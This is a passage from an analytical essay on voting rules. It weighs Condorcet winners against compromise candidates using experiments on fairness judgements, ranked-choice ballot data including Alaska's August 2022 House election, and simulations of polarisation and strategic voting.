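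None of this is a reason to elect B in Election 2 or D in Election 3. A is the Condorcet winner in both, so under minimax no group of voters could have obtained a result they all prefer by staying home. If all 49 of A's opponents in Election 2 had stayed home, A would have won unanimously. Participation and reinforcement also don't settle the choice between A and the compromise candidates, because rules that satisfy both criteria elect different winners. Plurality and the Borda count elect A in each election, while the anti-plurality rule elects B in Election 2 and D in Election 3.

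## Which outcome people choose for others

The two sides disagree about Election 2 because they have different views of what is fair. Experiments can at least show which view more people hold.

The most thorough studies are by the economists Ambuehl and Bernheim. In *Interpreting the Will of the People* (2021), they asked people to choose for groups of strangers whose rankings of the options were visible. The American Economic Review published a revised version, *Social Preferences over Ordinal Outcomes*, in May 2026. The main finding is that most people care more about sparing others their last choice than about giving them their first.

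### Choosing for five strangers

In the main experiment, 405 Swiss students each saw how five other people ranked a few options, usually three, and picked the option they considered best for the group. In the work setting, the five were online workers who would each earn $15 for a task such as transcribing audio or filtering hate speech, and each option was a way of dividing five tasks among them. In the political setting, the five were Swiss citizens, and the options were parties that might receive a donation of 30 francs (about $34).

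Students saw the options as geometric symbols, so they couldn't favour a party they liked or decide that a worker was wrong to dislike a task. They could hide an option on the screen, which made head-to-head comparisons easy. Their choices didn't affect their own pay. One student in four was matched with a real group, whose rankings appeared unlabelled among the others, so any choice might affect a real group.

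In the work setting, the students judged 17 sets of three-option rankings. In the five below, a majority of the group ranks one option first, and its main rival is a compromise:

| Places of the majority's favourite | Places of the compromise | Chose the favourite | Chose the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 first, 2 last | 2 first, 3 second | 13% | 86% |
| 3 first, 2 last | 1 first, 4 second | 24% | 75% |
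| 3 first, 2 last | 5 second | 38% | 61% |
| 3 first, 2 last | 4 second, 1 last | 72% | 25% |
| 4 first, 1 last | 5 second | 70% | 29% |

In the third row, as in Election 2, three people rank the options in one order and two rank them in the reverse order. The majority's favourite wins under both Condorcet methods and the Borda count, but 61 per cent of the students chose the option that everyone ranked second.

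When only one person in five ranked the majority's favourite last, 70 per cent of the students chose that favourite over the compromise. They chose the compromise more often when it was somebody's first choice. This gives FairVote's position only a little support, because in one set of four-option rankings 62 per cent of the students chose an option that nobody ranked first, while 4 per cent chose the instant-runoff winner.

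The compromise in the fourth row loses both of its contests by 3 to 2, so it is a Condorcet loser, but a quarter of the students still chose it. It is a weaker candidate than D in Election 3 because one person ranks it last. With three options, at least one person must rank a candidate last if it beats no one, so these rankings can't show how many people would choose D.

### Which rules fit the choices

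Ambuehl and Bernheim also looked for the rule, if any, behind each student's choices. They worked out what 22 rules would choose from each of the 17 sets of rankings. They assumed that each student follows one rule but sometimes picks at random, and calculated which rule and error rate best explained that student's 17 choices. They included a reversed version of every rule to detect anyone trying to harm the group, but hardly any student fitted one.

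In the 2021 version, 62.5 per cent of the students made choices that fitted a scoring rule giving 1 point for a first place and more than 0.5 for a second. These rules favour compromise more than the Borda count does. The two most common patterns were the Borda count and rules close to anti-plurality, with more than 0.8 points for a second place. Together they fitted 30 to 40 per cent of the students, depending on whether the calculation included options that students called equally good. About 5 per cent fitted a runoff rule and 1 per cent fitted plurality.

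Fewer than 5 per cent of the students fitted the Condorcet rule. The share rose to 10.6 per cent when Ambuehl and Bernheim allowed every possible way of resolving cycles, although some of the increase would have occurred by chance. The students' assigned rules described their choices well. About 42 per cent of the students matched their rule on all 17 sets, and the average student's errors were equivalent to choosing at random on 1.7 sets.

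In Election 2, nearly all the rules that favour compromise more than Borda would elect B, while the Borda count itself narrowly elects A.

Two sets of four-option rankings gave a more direct test. In each, the Condorcet winner was ranked lower overall than a rival it beat head-to-head, so students had to choose between the head-to-head result and the overall rankings. About a fifth of students chose the Condorcet winner in each set, and 11.6 per cent chose it in both. Some of these students probably had another rule in mind, and Ambuehl and Bernheim estimate that 6 to 7 per cent of students were following the Condorcet criterion.

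Head-to-head majorities still seem to have influenced the students' choices. In one of the 17 sets, the five-voter election described earlier, X beats Y head-to-head but ties with Y under every scoring rule. The students chose X over Y by 62 to 37 per cent. Many of those who usually judged by the candidates' places in the rankings may have used the head-to-head result to break the tie.

The students were also somewhat more majoritarian about politics than about chores. On the seven sets of rankings used in both settings, the share of students fitting a rule with *s* above 0.5 was about 14 percentage points lower for politics. Most still favoured compromise, but a defender of the criterion can fairly say that the political results are the relevant ones for elections.

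Kara and Sertel studied the same question in 2005. According to Ambuehl and Bernheim, their experiment compared Condorcet's rule, Borda's rule and the majoritarian compromise, using four sets of rankings and hypothetical choices among abstract options. That design could not have detected the most common pattern among the Swiss students, because none of the three rules is a scoring rule with *s* above 0.5.

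### What happens when the third option disappears

The students did accept majority rule between two options. When three people preferred one and two preferred the other, 99.3 per cent of them sided with the three. The majoritarian case for the Condorcet criterion starts from this judgement and adds that a losing candidate should not affect the choice between the other two. Ambuehl and Bernheim tested that second step with these rankings:

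| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | Y > X > Z |
| 1 | X > Y > Z |
| 1 | X > Z > Y |

Y is the majority's favourite, but one person ranks Y last, while X is first or second for everyone. Students chose from these rankings in full, then with Z unavailable but still visible in the rankings. They also faced a separate choice between two options with no third option in sight:

| What the students saw | Chose X | Chose Y |
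|---|---|---|
| All three options available | 63.0% | 36.5% |
| Z unavailable but still ranked | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Z missing from the rankings too | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Support for the compromise changed little when nobody could choose Z, but almost nobody chose the compromise without knowing where people ranked Z. In a second test of the same kind, making the losing option unavailable had a somewhat larger effect, cutting support for the compromise from 75 to 64 per cent, and again almost nobody chose the compromise when the rankings omitted that option.

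This is relevant to the dilemma over C's withdrawal from Election 2. Nearly all the students kept majority rule for two options, but most of them let a third option change the result. Their position is coherent if C's place in the rankings is evidence of how much voters dislike A. The drawback is that if C never stands, that evidence is missing and A wins.

The students seem to have treated a choice's place in a ranking partly as evidence of how people felt about it. Ambuehl and Bernheim asked them to estimate how much the workers and citizens valued their first, second and third choices. Students who thought a second choice was nearly as good as a first tended to follow rules with a higher *s*, although the link was weak and was not statistically significant in the work setting alone. But a student's rule in one setting predicted their rule in the other well, even though their estimates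 for the two settings were unrelated. So part of their concern about last places did not depend on guesses about people's feelings.

### Americans, Swedes and German legislators

Students might be unusual, so Ambuehl and Bernheim ran a shorter experiment with 805 American and 712 Swedish citizens, choosing the two countries for their different political traditions. Participants decided which of four charities should receive $20 or 170 kronor on behalf of five fellow citizens. The results were almost the same in both countries and resembled the students' results. In the two direct tests, 8.0 per cent of the Americans and 5.8 per cent of the Swedes chose the Condorcet winner both times.

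Survey respondents also compared two imaginary candidates for national leader. Most citizens love or hate the first. The second is nobody's favourite, but most citizens would be "ok" with him. About 80 per cent of respondents said that the second better represents the will of the citizens. But respondents weren't told that a majority loves the first candidate, so some may have imagined one whom most people hate. That candidate would lose head-to-head to the compromise candidate, so a majoritarian would also choose the second.

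The University of Zurich's *Choosing for others*, a summary of the published study, concludes that most voting methods in use do the opposite of what people consider fair, because voters can support candidates they like but can do little against those they dislike. This is a reasonable complaint about plurality, but it applies less to Condorcet methods, under which a voter who ranks a candidate last counts against that candidate in every head-to-head contest. In Election 2, however, the 49 voters who rank the winner last are too few to defeat that candidate.

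Politicians seem to share the public's view. Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023), in *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, invited all 2,588 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments to take part in a similar experiment, and 423 did. The legislators saw six sets of rankings and decided which of three unnamed political foundations should receive €30 on behalf of five citizens. On average they also put much more weight on avoiding last choices than on granting first ones. This tendency was strongest in the centre parties and weakest in those furthest to the left and right. The legislators' choices did not differ significantly from those of more than a thousand members of the public.

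The legislators also estimated how much citizens would pay to bring about or prevent a donation to their first, second and last choices. If the legislators had maximised the total of these amounts, they would have sided with the majority far more often. Their choices fit better with a wish to reduce inequality between winners and losers. It is therefore hard to use the German study to support B on grounds of total welfare, because the legislators seem to have chosen compromises even where they believed the total would be lower.

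### Elections with money at stake

The people choosing in these studies had nothing to gain or lose. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2022), in *Voting for Compromises*, held elections in which the winning option determined the voters' own pay. They had 5,820 participants in electorates of 6, 30 and 1,200. Each electorate contained three types of voter, usually in equal numbers, and everyone could see what each option would pay to each type. In the first two of their four "societies", the payments were:

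| Option | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest 1 | 95 | 55 | 45 |
| Self-interest 2 | 45 | 95 | 55 |
| Self-interest 3 | 55 | 45 | 95 |
| Equity (Society 1 only) | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Efficiency (Society 2 only) | 90 | 80 | 40 |

Under plurality, options that favoured a single group won very often. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier used voters' separately stated preferences to work out the outcomes that two other methods would have produced: a two-round system and the single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates and transfers their ballots. Those outcomes were even more extreme. The Borda count instead consistently favoured equity, while approval voting favoured efficiency if it benefited a majority and equity if it did not.

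This supports the Condorcet criterion fairly well, so it shouldn't be read as evidence against majority rule in general. In Society 1, Equity is everyone's second choice and no group has a majority, so it beats each of the other options by two to one and is the Condorcet winner. Approval voting and the Borda count tended to favour the Condorcet winner, while plurality often missed it.

In Society 2, Efficiency has the highest total payment but loses to Self-interest 1 and Self-interest 2 by two to one, so a Condorcet method might pass it over. The criterion does not require this, because the three self-interest options form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner. The remaining societies offer both compromises. Based on the payments, Society 3 has a cycle and Equity is the Condorcet winner in Society 4. None of these elections puts a compromise against a candidate like A, because no option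 can have a first-choice majority with three equal groups.

### Would the voters accept it?

An impartial chooser is a good judge of fairness in one respect, because they have no side to favour. But an election also has to produce a result that the voters will accept, including A's 51 supporters in Election 2.

In *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) asked people who had a side themselves to choose a method for allocating real money. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, chose between plurality and MaxParC, the lottery method that makes approval of a compromise conditional on other people's. A sizeable share preferred MaxParC, but this depended heavily on their position in the group, and those in the majority strongly preferred majoritarian voting methods.

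That may be only self-interest. If so, it doesn't prove that majority rule is fair, just as a minority's liking for MaxParC doesn't prove that majority rule is unfair. Still, it suggests that A's supporters would not welcome a rule that elects B merely because outsiders consider B fairer.

People can also care about who decides, whatever the decision. The German study asked members of the public whether they would rather leave the choices to politicians or to other citizens. They were so averse to politicians that their beliefs about what each group would choose did not affect their answers. Similarly, people might approve of a kind supervisor who gives five workers their second choice but object to an electoral rule that does the same to 51 voters who had won a majority. Ambuehl and Bernheim's experiment doesn't test this because they deliberately kept ideas about fair procedure out of it.

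People also don't necessarily choose a rule for the results it would produce. Ambuehl and Bernheim point out that someone might like the sound of a rule but reject it after seeing what it implies. They also cite an informal vote, reported by Laslier in 2012, in which 22 voting theorists compared 18 rules. Approval voting came first and instant-runoff voting second, although runoff rules fitted few of the students' choices.

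Unlike voters in an election, the workers and citizens whom the students chose for didn't know how anyone would use their rankings, so they had no reason to misstate them. Ambuehl and Bernheim add in the revised version that the principles that make such manipulation difficult tend to produce results people find unappealing.

The experiments still weaken one common defence of the criterion, that most people looking on would consider A the fair winner. A majoritarian can argue instead that overruling 51 voters is wrong, or that those voters would not accept it. The German public underestimated how much other citizens and politicians favour compromise. If A's supporters do the same, they may expect more sympathy than they would get.

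## What real elections show

The choice between these rules matters in practice only if they often elect different people. Researchers can check this with ballots from past ranked-choice elections, since the same rankings can be used to find the winner under any ranked method.

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected ballots from 182 American elections in which no candidate had a first-choice majority. All but one had a Condorcet winner, and instant-runoff voting elected that candidate in every case except Burlington in 2009 and Alaska in August 2022, or 179 of 181 elections. Foley and Maskin cite the same study but report 185 elections, all but two of which had a Condorcet winner.

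The legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos found much the same in Australia. Foley and Maskin report from his *Finding Condorcet* (2024) that of the 155 New South Wales elections without a first-choice majority, all but one had a Condorcet winner. They also accept his finding that a Condorcet method would have changed very few results in the hundreds of ranked-choice elections he covers.

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined several larger collections, which include elections with a first-choice majority:

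| Elections | Number | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish councils, 2012–2022 | 1,070 | 14 |
| New South Wales and Victoria, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 5,884 |

The Australian data come from Stephanopoulos, so the two accounts seem to disagree about one mayoral race. The online polls are the real exception. Even those with a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 voters and had nine options, while the American elections averaged about 71,000 voters and five candidates. Cycles and ties are common when a small group chooses among many options. Under minimax, the no-show paradox can occur only when there is no Condorcet winner, so it should be a greater concern for committees than for statewide elections.

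Even the two American cycles were nearly ties. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, the narrowest of the three majorities was 46 votes.

### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska changed its electoral system in November 2020. *Alaska's New Electoral System*, by Reilly, Lublin and Wright, describes a primary open to all parties, which sends four candidates to a general election under instant-runoff voting. Supporters said the system would reduce polarisation, while critics feared it would weaken the parties and make polarisation worse.

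The first election under the new system was for the state's only seat in the House of Representatives. The three main candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, of whom Begich was the less extreme. Graham-Squire and McCune give the ballots, without write-in candidates:

| Voters | Share | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 47,407 | 25.1% | Peltola > Begich > Palin |
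| 4,647 | 2.5% | Peltola > Palin > Begich |
| 23,733 | 12.6% | Peltola only |
| 34,078 | 18.1% | Palin > Begich > Peltola |
| 3,659 | 1.9% | Palin > Peltola > Begich |
| 21,237 | 11.3% | Palin only |
| 27,070 | 14.4% | Begich > Palin > Peltola |
| 15,478 | 8.2% | Begich > Peltola > Palin |
| 11,262 | 6.0% | Begich only |

If a ranked candidate counts as preferred to an unranked one, the three contests are:

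- Begich beats Palin by 101,217 to 63,621.
- Begich beats Peltola by 87,888 to 79,446.
- Peltola beats Palin by 91,265 to 86,044.

Begich was therefore the Condorcet winner. But he had only 28.5 per cent of first choices, against Palin's 31.3 and Peltola's 40.2, so instant-runoff voting eliminated him and Peltola won the final round. (The text of Graham-Squire and McCune's paper gives Begich 93,052 votes against Peltola, but the ballots in its table add up to the lower figure.)

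Begich's lead over Peltola is less secure than his lead over Palin, because 21,237 voters ranked only Palin and so gave no preference between Begich and Peltola. Peltola would have needed about 70 per cent of them to overtake him. That is very unlikely, since nine in ten of the Palin voters who named a second choice picked Begich.

The pattern is the same as in Election 1. About 28 per cent of voters ranked Begich last or left him off their ballots, compared with 50 per cent for Peltola and 52 per cent for Palin. Here, as in Burlington, someone looking for a consensus candidate would have chosen the Condorcet winner. The election also had a no-show paradox. If 5,400 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed at home, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola.

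The same three candidates ran again in November, along with a fourth who won less than 2 per cent. This time Peltola was both the Condorcet winner and the instant-runoff winner. Graham-Squire and McCune think higher turnout probably explains her gains. Whether a system elects the Condorcet winner can depend on who votes in a particular month, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from either result.

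### National elections in 59 countries

In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) looked for cycles in surveys taken after 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections. More than 424,000 respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings and tallied each head-to-head contest. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters.

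Ideology is the likely reason. In their earlier discussion paper, a respondent's rating of a party falls by almost half a point for every point separating the respondent from the party on an 11-point left-right scale. Voters who judge parties mainly by distance have roughly single-peaked preferences, which rule out cycles.

The discussion paper also compares Condorcet winners with actual winners, and they differ much more often than in the ranked-choice data. The Condorcet winner won about four in five presidential elections, but under proportional representation was the largest party only 61 per cent of the time. In 2010, the Dutch liberal party D66 was the Condorcet winner even though it was only the sixth-largest party, with 7 per cent of the vote. Some of these differences may be sampling error, since the average survey had about 1,730 respondents. But they also suggest that instant-runoff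 elections, which nearly always choose the Condorcet winner, are a poor guide to how much the criterion would change results elsewhere.

Polarising parties often came out as Condorcet losers, meaning that they would lose to every other party head-to-head. The Swiss People's Party was one in 2011, according to the survey, even though it won the largest share of the vote. In Germany in 2017, the far-right AfD won more seats than three parties that would each have beaten it head-to-head. This supports the claim that the criterion favours compromise, at least where there are many parties and none has a majority.

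The discussion paper's totals are more trustworthy than its individual results, some of which are hard to believe. It reports that Vicente Fox won Mexico's presidency in 2000 despite being the Condorcet loser, and that the centrist François Bayrou was the Condorcet loser in France in 2012.

### Would Condorcet voting elect more moderate candidates?

Ballots from past elections can't show what would happen if an electorate became more divided, so some researchers use simulations. *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization* (Atkinson and Ganz, 2023) explains why instant-runoff voting might then fail. Its model has a moderate at the median voter's position and one rival on each side.

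For example, suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, with the moderate at 0 and the rivals at −0.8 and 0.8. The moderate is the closest candidate for everyone between −0.4 and 0.4, and so gets 40 per cent of first choices, while each rival gets 30 per cent. If half of the voters between −0.5 and 0.5 move outside that range, the moderate falls to 20 per cent and is eliminated first, but would still beat either rival head to head by 60 to 40.

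Polarisation can also help the moderate, because the rivals may move outwards too and leave more voters in between. Atkinson and Ganz find that it usually hurts the moderate more than it helps, unless only the voters who were already extreme become more extreme.

Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, tested the idea with American survey data. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, describe the design:

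1. Place each state's voters on a line according to how strongly they identify with either party, using a survey of more than 50,000 people.
2. Generate 100,000 voters for the state and pick four of them at random as candidates.
3. Have every voter rank all four candidates by distance.
4. Find the instant-runoff and Condorcet winners, and repeat the process 100,000 times.

Condorcet winners were much closer to the median voter, especially in states with two large opposing camps. Atkinson and colleagues conclude that reformers worried about polarisation should look beyond instant-runoff voting.

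McCune and colleagues reran the simulations with voters who behave more like real ones. They placed voters by ideology instead of party loyalty, and let them leave distant candidates off their ballots. The cut-off was such that about a third of voters ranked only one candidate, as in real American elections. In another version, voters also misjudged where candidates stood and stayed at home if no candidate was close enough. With four candidates and two opposing camps, the average distances from the median voter were:

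| Voters' behaviour | Instant-runoff winner | Condorcet winner | Extra distance under instant-runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank everyone accurately | 0.142 | 0.101 | 40.6% |
| Leave out distant candidates | 0.148 | 0.144 | 2.8% |
| Also misjudge positions and abstain | 0.183 | 0.173 | 5.8% |

Incomplete ballots account for most of the change. In Election 1, for example, Purple beats Red only because Blue's 30 supporters rank Purple second. If more than ten of them rank only Blue, Red beats Purple and becomes the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet method can find a compromise candidate only if voters on the wings indicate which of the other candidates they prefer.

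This is a serious problem for the polarisation argument, but it may be less severe than the simulations suggest. McCune and colleagues admit that a voter on the far left might rank a distant moderate to keep out someone worse. Begich won both of his head-to-head contests even though 36 per cent of Palin's voters and 31 per cent of Peltola's ranked nobody else. The simulations' randomly chosen candidates are also unlike real ones. In one set of Michigan simulations, the two methods chose different winners about 35 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent in the American ballot data.

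The rerun offers some support to those who would count places in the ranking. In the most realistic version with two opposing camps and four candidates, the Condorcet method was not the most moderate in any state. The Borda count came closest to the median voter in 21 states, and Bucklin voting, which works like the majoritarian compromise, did so in 29. (The total includes the District of Columbia, and instant-runoff voting came first in Vermont.)

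Mathematica's *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* is more favourable to Condorcet methods. It simulated more than half a million Senate elections under eight rules and several scenarios, including incomplete ballots, and found that Condorcet methods consistently outperformed the rest by a large margin. But its tests included whether a rule resisted spoilers, elected the candidate whom majorities preferred, and elected a centrist. Condorcet methods are bound to do well on the majority-preference test, so their overall lead is weak evidence that they elect more moderate candidates.

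### Centrists who never stand

Foley and Maskin have a different answer to Stephanopoulos. They argue that his data omit the elections that matter most, because centrists who expect to lose don't run. Their main example is the 2022 Senate election in Ohio. Rob Portman, a traditional Republican, retired instead of facing a primary that he would probably have lost to a candidate backed by Donald Trump. JD Vance became the Republican nominee and Tim Ryan the Democratic one. Foley and Maskin suggest how Ohioans might have ranked all three. The figures are their guess, not the result of a poll:

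| Percentage of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 38 | Ryan > Portman > Vance |
| 7 | Portman > Ryan > Vance |
| 9 | Portman > Vance > Ryan |
| 46 | Vance > Portman > Ryan |

On these numbers, Portman comes third on first choices but wins head-to-head against Vance, 54 to 46, and Ryan, 62 to 38. Vance wins under both plurality and instant-runoff voting. Foley and Maskin see the same problem in the decisions of two other centrist senators, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, not to run in 2024.

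If Condorcet voting drew more centrists into elections, the voting rules would pick different winners more often than they do now, and the argument is right that no count of existing ballots could show this. The Dutch results also lend some support to the argument, since a small compromise party survives there under a system that doesn't put small parties at a disadvantage.

The Ohio example, however, assumes that all of Ryan's supporters would rank Portman second. In Alaska, 31 per cent of Peltola's voters ranked only her. If the same share of Ryan's supporters ranked only him, Portman would lose to Vance by about 42 per cent to 46, and so would not be the Condorcet winner.

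A little evidence suggests that voting rules affect who stands. The Electoral Reform Research Group's *Insights from Maine and Other States* compared 12 competitive federal elections in 2020 and found that Maine's, which used ranked-choice voting, were more open to new parties and candidates than elections elsewhere under plurality or runoffs. One candidate also departed from the national pattern of polarisation. Twelve elections are too few to show how Condorcet voting would affect centrists, but they give some reason to doubt that the field of candidates would stay the same.

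Foley and Maskin propose a system that would deal with both problems. The top three candidates from a non-partisan primary would advance to the general election, where voters would choose between each pair. In Ohio, voters would have chosen between Ryan and Portman, Ryan and Vance, and Portman and Vance. Ryan's supporters would see a separate question about Portman and Vance, which might encourage more of them to express a preference. Voters could also submit circular preferences, a possibility Saari and Risse disagreed about.

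Foley and Maskin acknowledge that few political elections have used a Condorcet method, and they urge American states to experiment with one. McCune and colleagues would also like to see a place adopt one, but they expect some resistance. With three candidates, a Condorcet winner who loses under instant-runoff voting always has the fewest first choices, so the public might see them as having the fewest votes. The proposed ballot would avoid this by not recording first choices.

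### The elections missing from the data

Almost all of this evidence concerns elections like Election 1, and very little of it concerns Elections 2 and 3, in which a majority ranks A first. Graham-Squire and McCune left such elections out because instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods cannot disagree there. They estimate that the United States had at least 100 of them, which would be more than a third of the total. Ohio's actual Senate election, without Portman, would have been another on Foley and Maskin's figures, since Vance beats Ryan 55 to 45.

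We could use rankings from these elections to find how often a majority's favourite is also the last choice of most other voters. We still wouldn't know whether a consensus candidate lost, because the ballots in Election 2 are the same whether voters like B almost as much as their favourite or barely more than their last choice.

The Borda count can reject a majority's favourite when there are enough candidates. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) applied several versions of it to about 420 American elections. Every version failed to elect the Condorcet winner more often than instant-runoff voting did. But under three versions, a candidate with a first-choice majority rarely lost. This happened less often than instant-runoff voting produced paradoxes of its own, the most common of which affected only 1.6 per cent of elections.

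In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, 93.4 per cent of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. The two winners were the same in 98 per cent of cases when the Condorcet winner was a social democratic or liberal party, but in only 85 per cent when it was conservative or Christian democratic. Conservative winners may have been more polarising, though the difference could also reflect which other parties were running. The Borda count elects A in the three-candidate version of Election 2, so agreement between the methods doesn't show that such elections are rare.

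To find such conflicts, researchers need to know how much voters like each candidate as well as how they rank them. Using American survey ratings, Merrill and Tideman found little difference in average utility between approval and Condorcet winners, which suggests that large conflicts were uncommon in the presidential elections surveyed. The professional society collected both approvals and rankings in its 1985 election, but the key contest was too close to call.

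Barbaro and Kurella's data could provide a much broader test, because their rankings come from respondents' ratings of the parties and candidates. For each election, one could check whether more than half of the respondents had the same favourite and whether another candidate had a higher average rating or far fewer very low ratings. Barbaro and Kurella do not report this comparison, but it would give a better estimate of how often elections like Election 2 happen than any collection of ranked ballots. Survey respondents also have little reason to exaggerate, since their answers don't affect who wins.

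## What strategic voting does to each position

B wins Election 2 under approval or score voting only if A's supporters report that they find B nearly as good as A, which makes A lose. Anyone who wants B elected therefore has to ask whether A's supporters would cast such ballots once they knew the likely result. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters rank three or more candidates and no single voter dictates the result, some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences (summarised in Green-Armytage 2013, *Strategic Voting and Nomination*). This problem affects every position in the dispute, but in different ways.

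### What A's supporters can do

Under approval voting, A's 51 supporters can guarantee A's win by approving only A, which leaves every rival with at most 49 approvals. Score voting gives the same result if the 51 give A the top rating and every other candidate zero. In Election 3, the 66 voters who rank A first can also approve only A, which cuts D's approvals from 99 to 33.

A small majority must be very disciplined for this to work. In Election 2, B can win if just three of A's supporters also approve of B. In Election 3, A needs only 34 of the 66 supporters to approve nobody else.

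The Borda count is harder for a majority to control. In the four-candidate version of Election 2, B beats A by 200 points to 153. If all 51 of A's supporters move B below D and vote A > D > B > C, A wins with 153 points to D's 151, B's 149 and C's 147. But if they also move B below C and vote A > D > C > B, they elect C, their real last choice, with 198 points.

A's opponents can also respond. With three candidates, each side always has an answer to the other:

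| A's 51 supporters | A's 49 opponents | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | C > B > A | 102 | 100 | 98 |
| A > B > C | B > C > A | 102 | 149 | 49 |
| A > C > B | B > C > A | 102 | 98 | 100 |
| A > C > B | C > B > A | 102 | 49 | 149 |

After the last row, A's supporters can go back to their honest ballots and win again. Green-Armytage compares eight common rules and notes that the Borda count is the only one that may have no stable result when there is a Condorcet winner. A result is stable if no group of voters could change it to its own benefit. Voters can also use a simpler tactic, which is to list fewer candidates. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* found that nearly half of the American elections it examined were vulnerable to this tactic under one version of the count.

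The anti-plurality rule, which elects whoever has the fewest last places, does protect B. A's opponents give A 49 last places, and A's 51 supporters are too few to give both B and C more than that. D is equally safe in Election 3. Purple is not safe in Election 1, where the honest ballots give Purple no last places, Red 30 and Blue 70. If 31 of Red's supporters move Purple to last place, Red wins. If all 45 do, Blue wins, which is their worst result.

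A compromise candidate can defeat a determined majority's favorite only under a rule that lets minorities block the majority's choice. Under approval and score voting, B wins only if some of A's supporters don't use their full voting power against B.

### When voters follow the polls

Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, works out what voters would do under approval voting if they cared only about who wins. A single ballot matters only when candidates are nearly tied for first place. In the model, each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, so any near-tie is possible. In a large electorate, though, some near-ties are vastly more likely than others, and the likeliest one involving any trailing candidate is with the expected winner. Voters should therefore compare everyone with that person:

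1. Approve every candidate you prefer to the expected winner.
2. Approve the expected winner only if you prefer them to the expected runner-up.
3. Approve nobody else.

Laslier's published version, *The Leader Rule* (2009), takes its title from this behaviour.

Suppose voters in Election 1 expect Purple to win and Red to come second. Red's 45 supporters approve only Red, Purple's 25 approve only Purple, and Blue's 30 approve both Blue and Purple. Purple wins as expected, with 55 approvals to Red's 45 and Blue's 30. If voters had expected Red to win and Purple to come second, they would have cast the same ballots, and their forecast would have been wrong.

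Laslier proves that this holds generally. If there is a Condorcet winner, and one rival does better against that candidate than any other rival does, the only stable result is that the Condorcet winner wins. The proof assumes that voters are never indifferent between candidates, they all have the same expectations, and no two candidates tie.

The theorem doesn't quite cover Election 2, because B and C do equally well against A. But A's supporters would approve only A whichever of the two they expected to come second, and A's opponents would approve both B and C, so A would win by 51 to 49. These ballots depend only on how voters rank the candidates, so A's supporters would not approve B whether they valued B at 0.9 or 0.1. The ballots would then no longer reflect how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another, which was the main reason for preferring approval voting.

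When there is no Condorcet winner, any forecast without ties is wrong. For example, if voters in Election 4 expect D to win with A second, D gets 33 approvals and the other three candidates get 66 each.

In *Voter coordination in elections*, Durand, Macé and Núñez (2024) reach a slightly weaker conclusion for three candidates: the Condorcet winner wins in at least one stable outcome under approval voting. In their simulations of voters who adjust their ballots over time, the Condorcet winner was almost always elected under approval voting, but not under plurality or anti-plurality.

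### Exaggerated ratings

Score voting lets a small group do more damage when no one else votes strategically. Darlington gives an example with 99 voters from the same bell-curve model as before, with A at the centre and B half a standard deviation to the right. Of the 99, 59 prefer A and 40 prefer B. With honest ratings, A averages 2.224 and B averages 2.125.

Suppose the six voters furthest to the right exaggerate by giving B the highest rating that anyone honestly gave either candidate, and A the lowest. The averages become 2.166 for A and 2.208 for B, so B wins an election that A should have won by 19 percentage points. Five voters would have been enough. Six can also overturn the result under majority judgment with a six-point scale.

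In a two-candidate race, exaggerating one's ratings can't backfire and doesn't require knowing how others will vote. Darlington therefore predicts that rating rules would turn into majority rule. If officials reported that more voters had preferred the loser, the losing side would suspect the winners of exaggerating and would do the same next time. Soon everyone would give one candidate the top rating and the other the bottom one.

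This seems right for two candidates if voters care more about winning than about giving an accurate opinion. With three candidates, a voter who uses only the top and bottom of the scale still has to decide which of those scores to give B. Score voting then works like approval voting, and Laslier's argument applies.

It is much less clear whether real voters behave this way. In the professional society's 1985 election, many of C's voters also approved of B, C's closest rival. A determined strategist would not have done so, but the approval ballots did not determine the outcome. Fargo, North Dakota, and St. Louis, Missouri, have since used approval voting in official elections, where voters have more reason to be strategic. But a ballot with one approval could come from a strategist or from someone who dislikes all the other candidates. A proper test would compare voters' ballots with their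 private ratings.

### Burying the Condorcet winner

Condorcet methods are vulnerable to a different tactic, called burying, in which voters hurt a strong rival by ranking that rival lower than they honestly would. Suppose Red's 45 supporters in Election 1 vote Red > Blue > Purple. Blue now beats Purple by 75 to 25, Red beats Blue by 70 to 30, and Purple beats Red by 55 to 45. This false cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, and minimax elects Red, who has the narrowest defeat. If Blue's supporters anticipated the tactic, they could prevent this by ranking Purple first, which would give Purple a first-choice majority.

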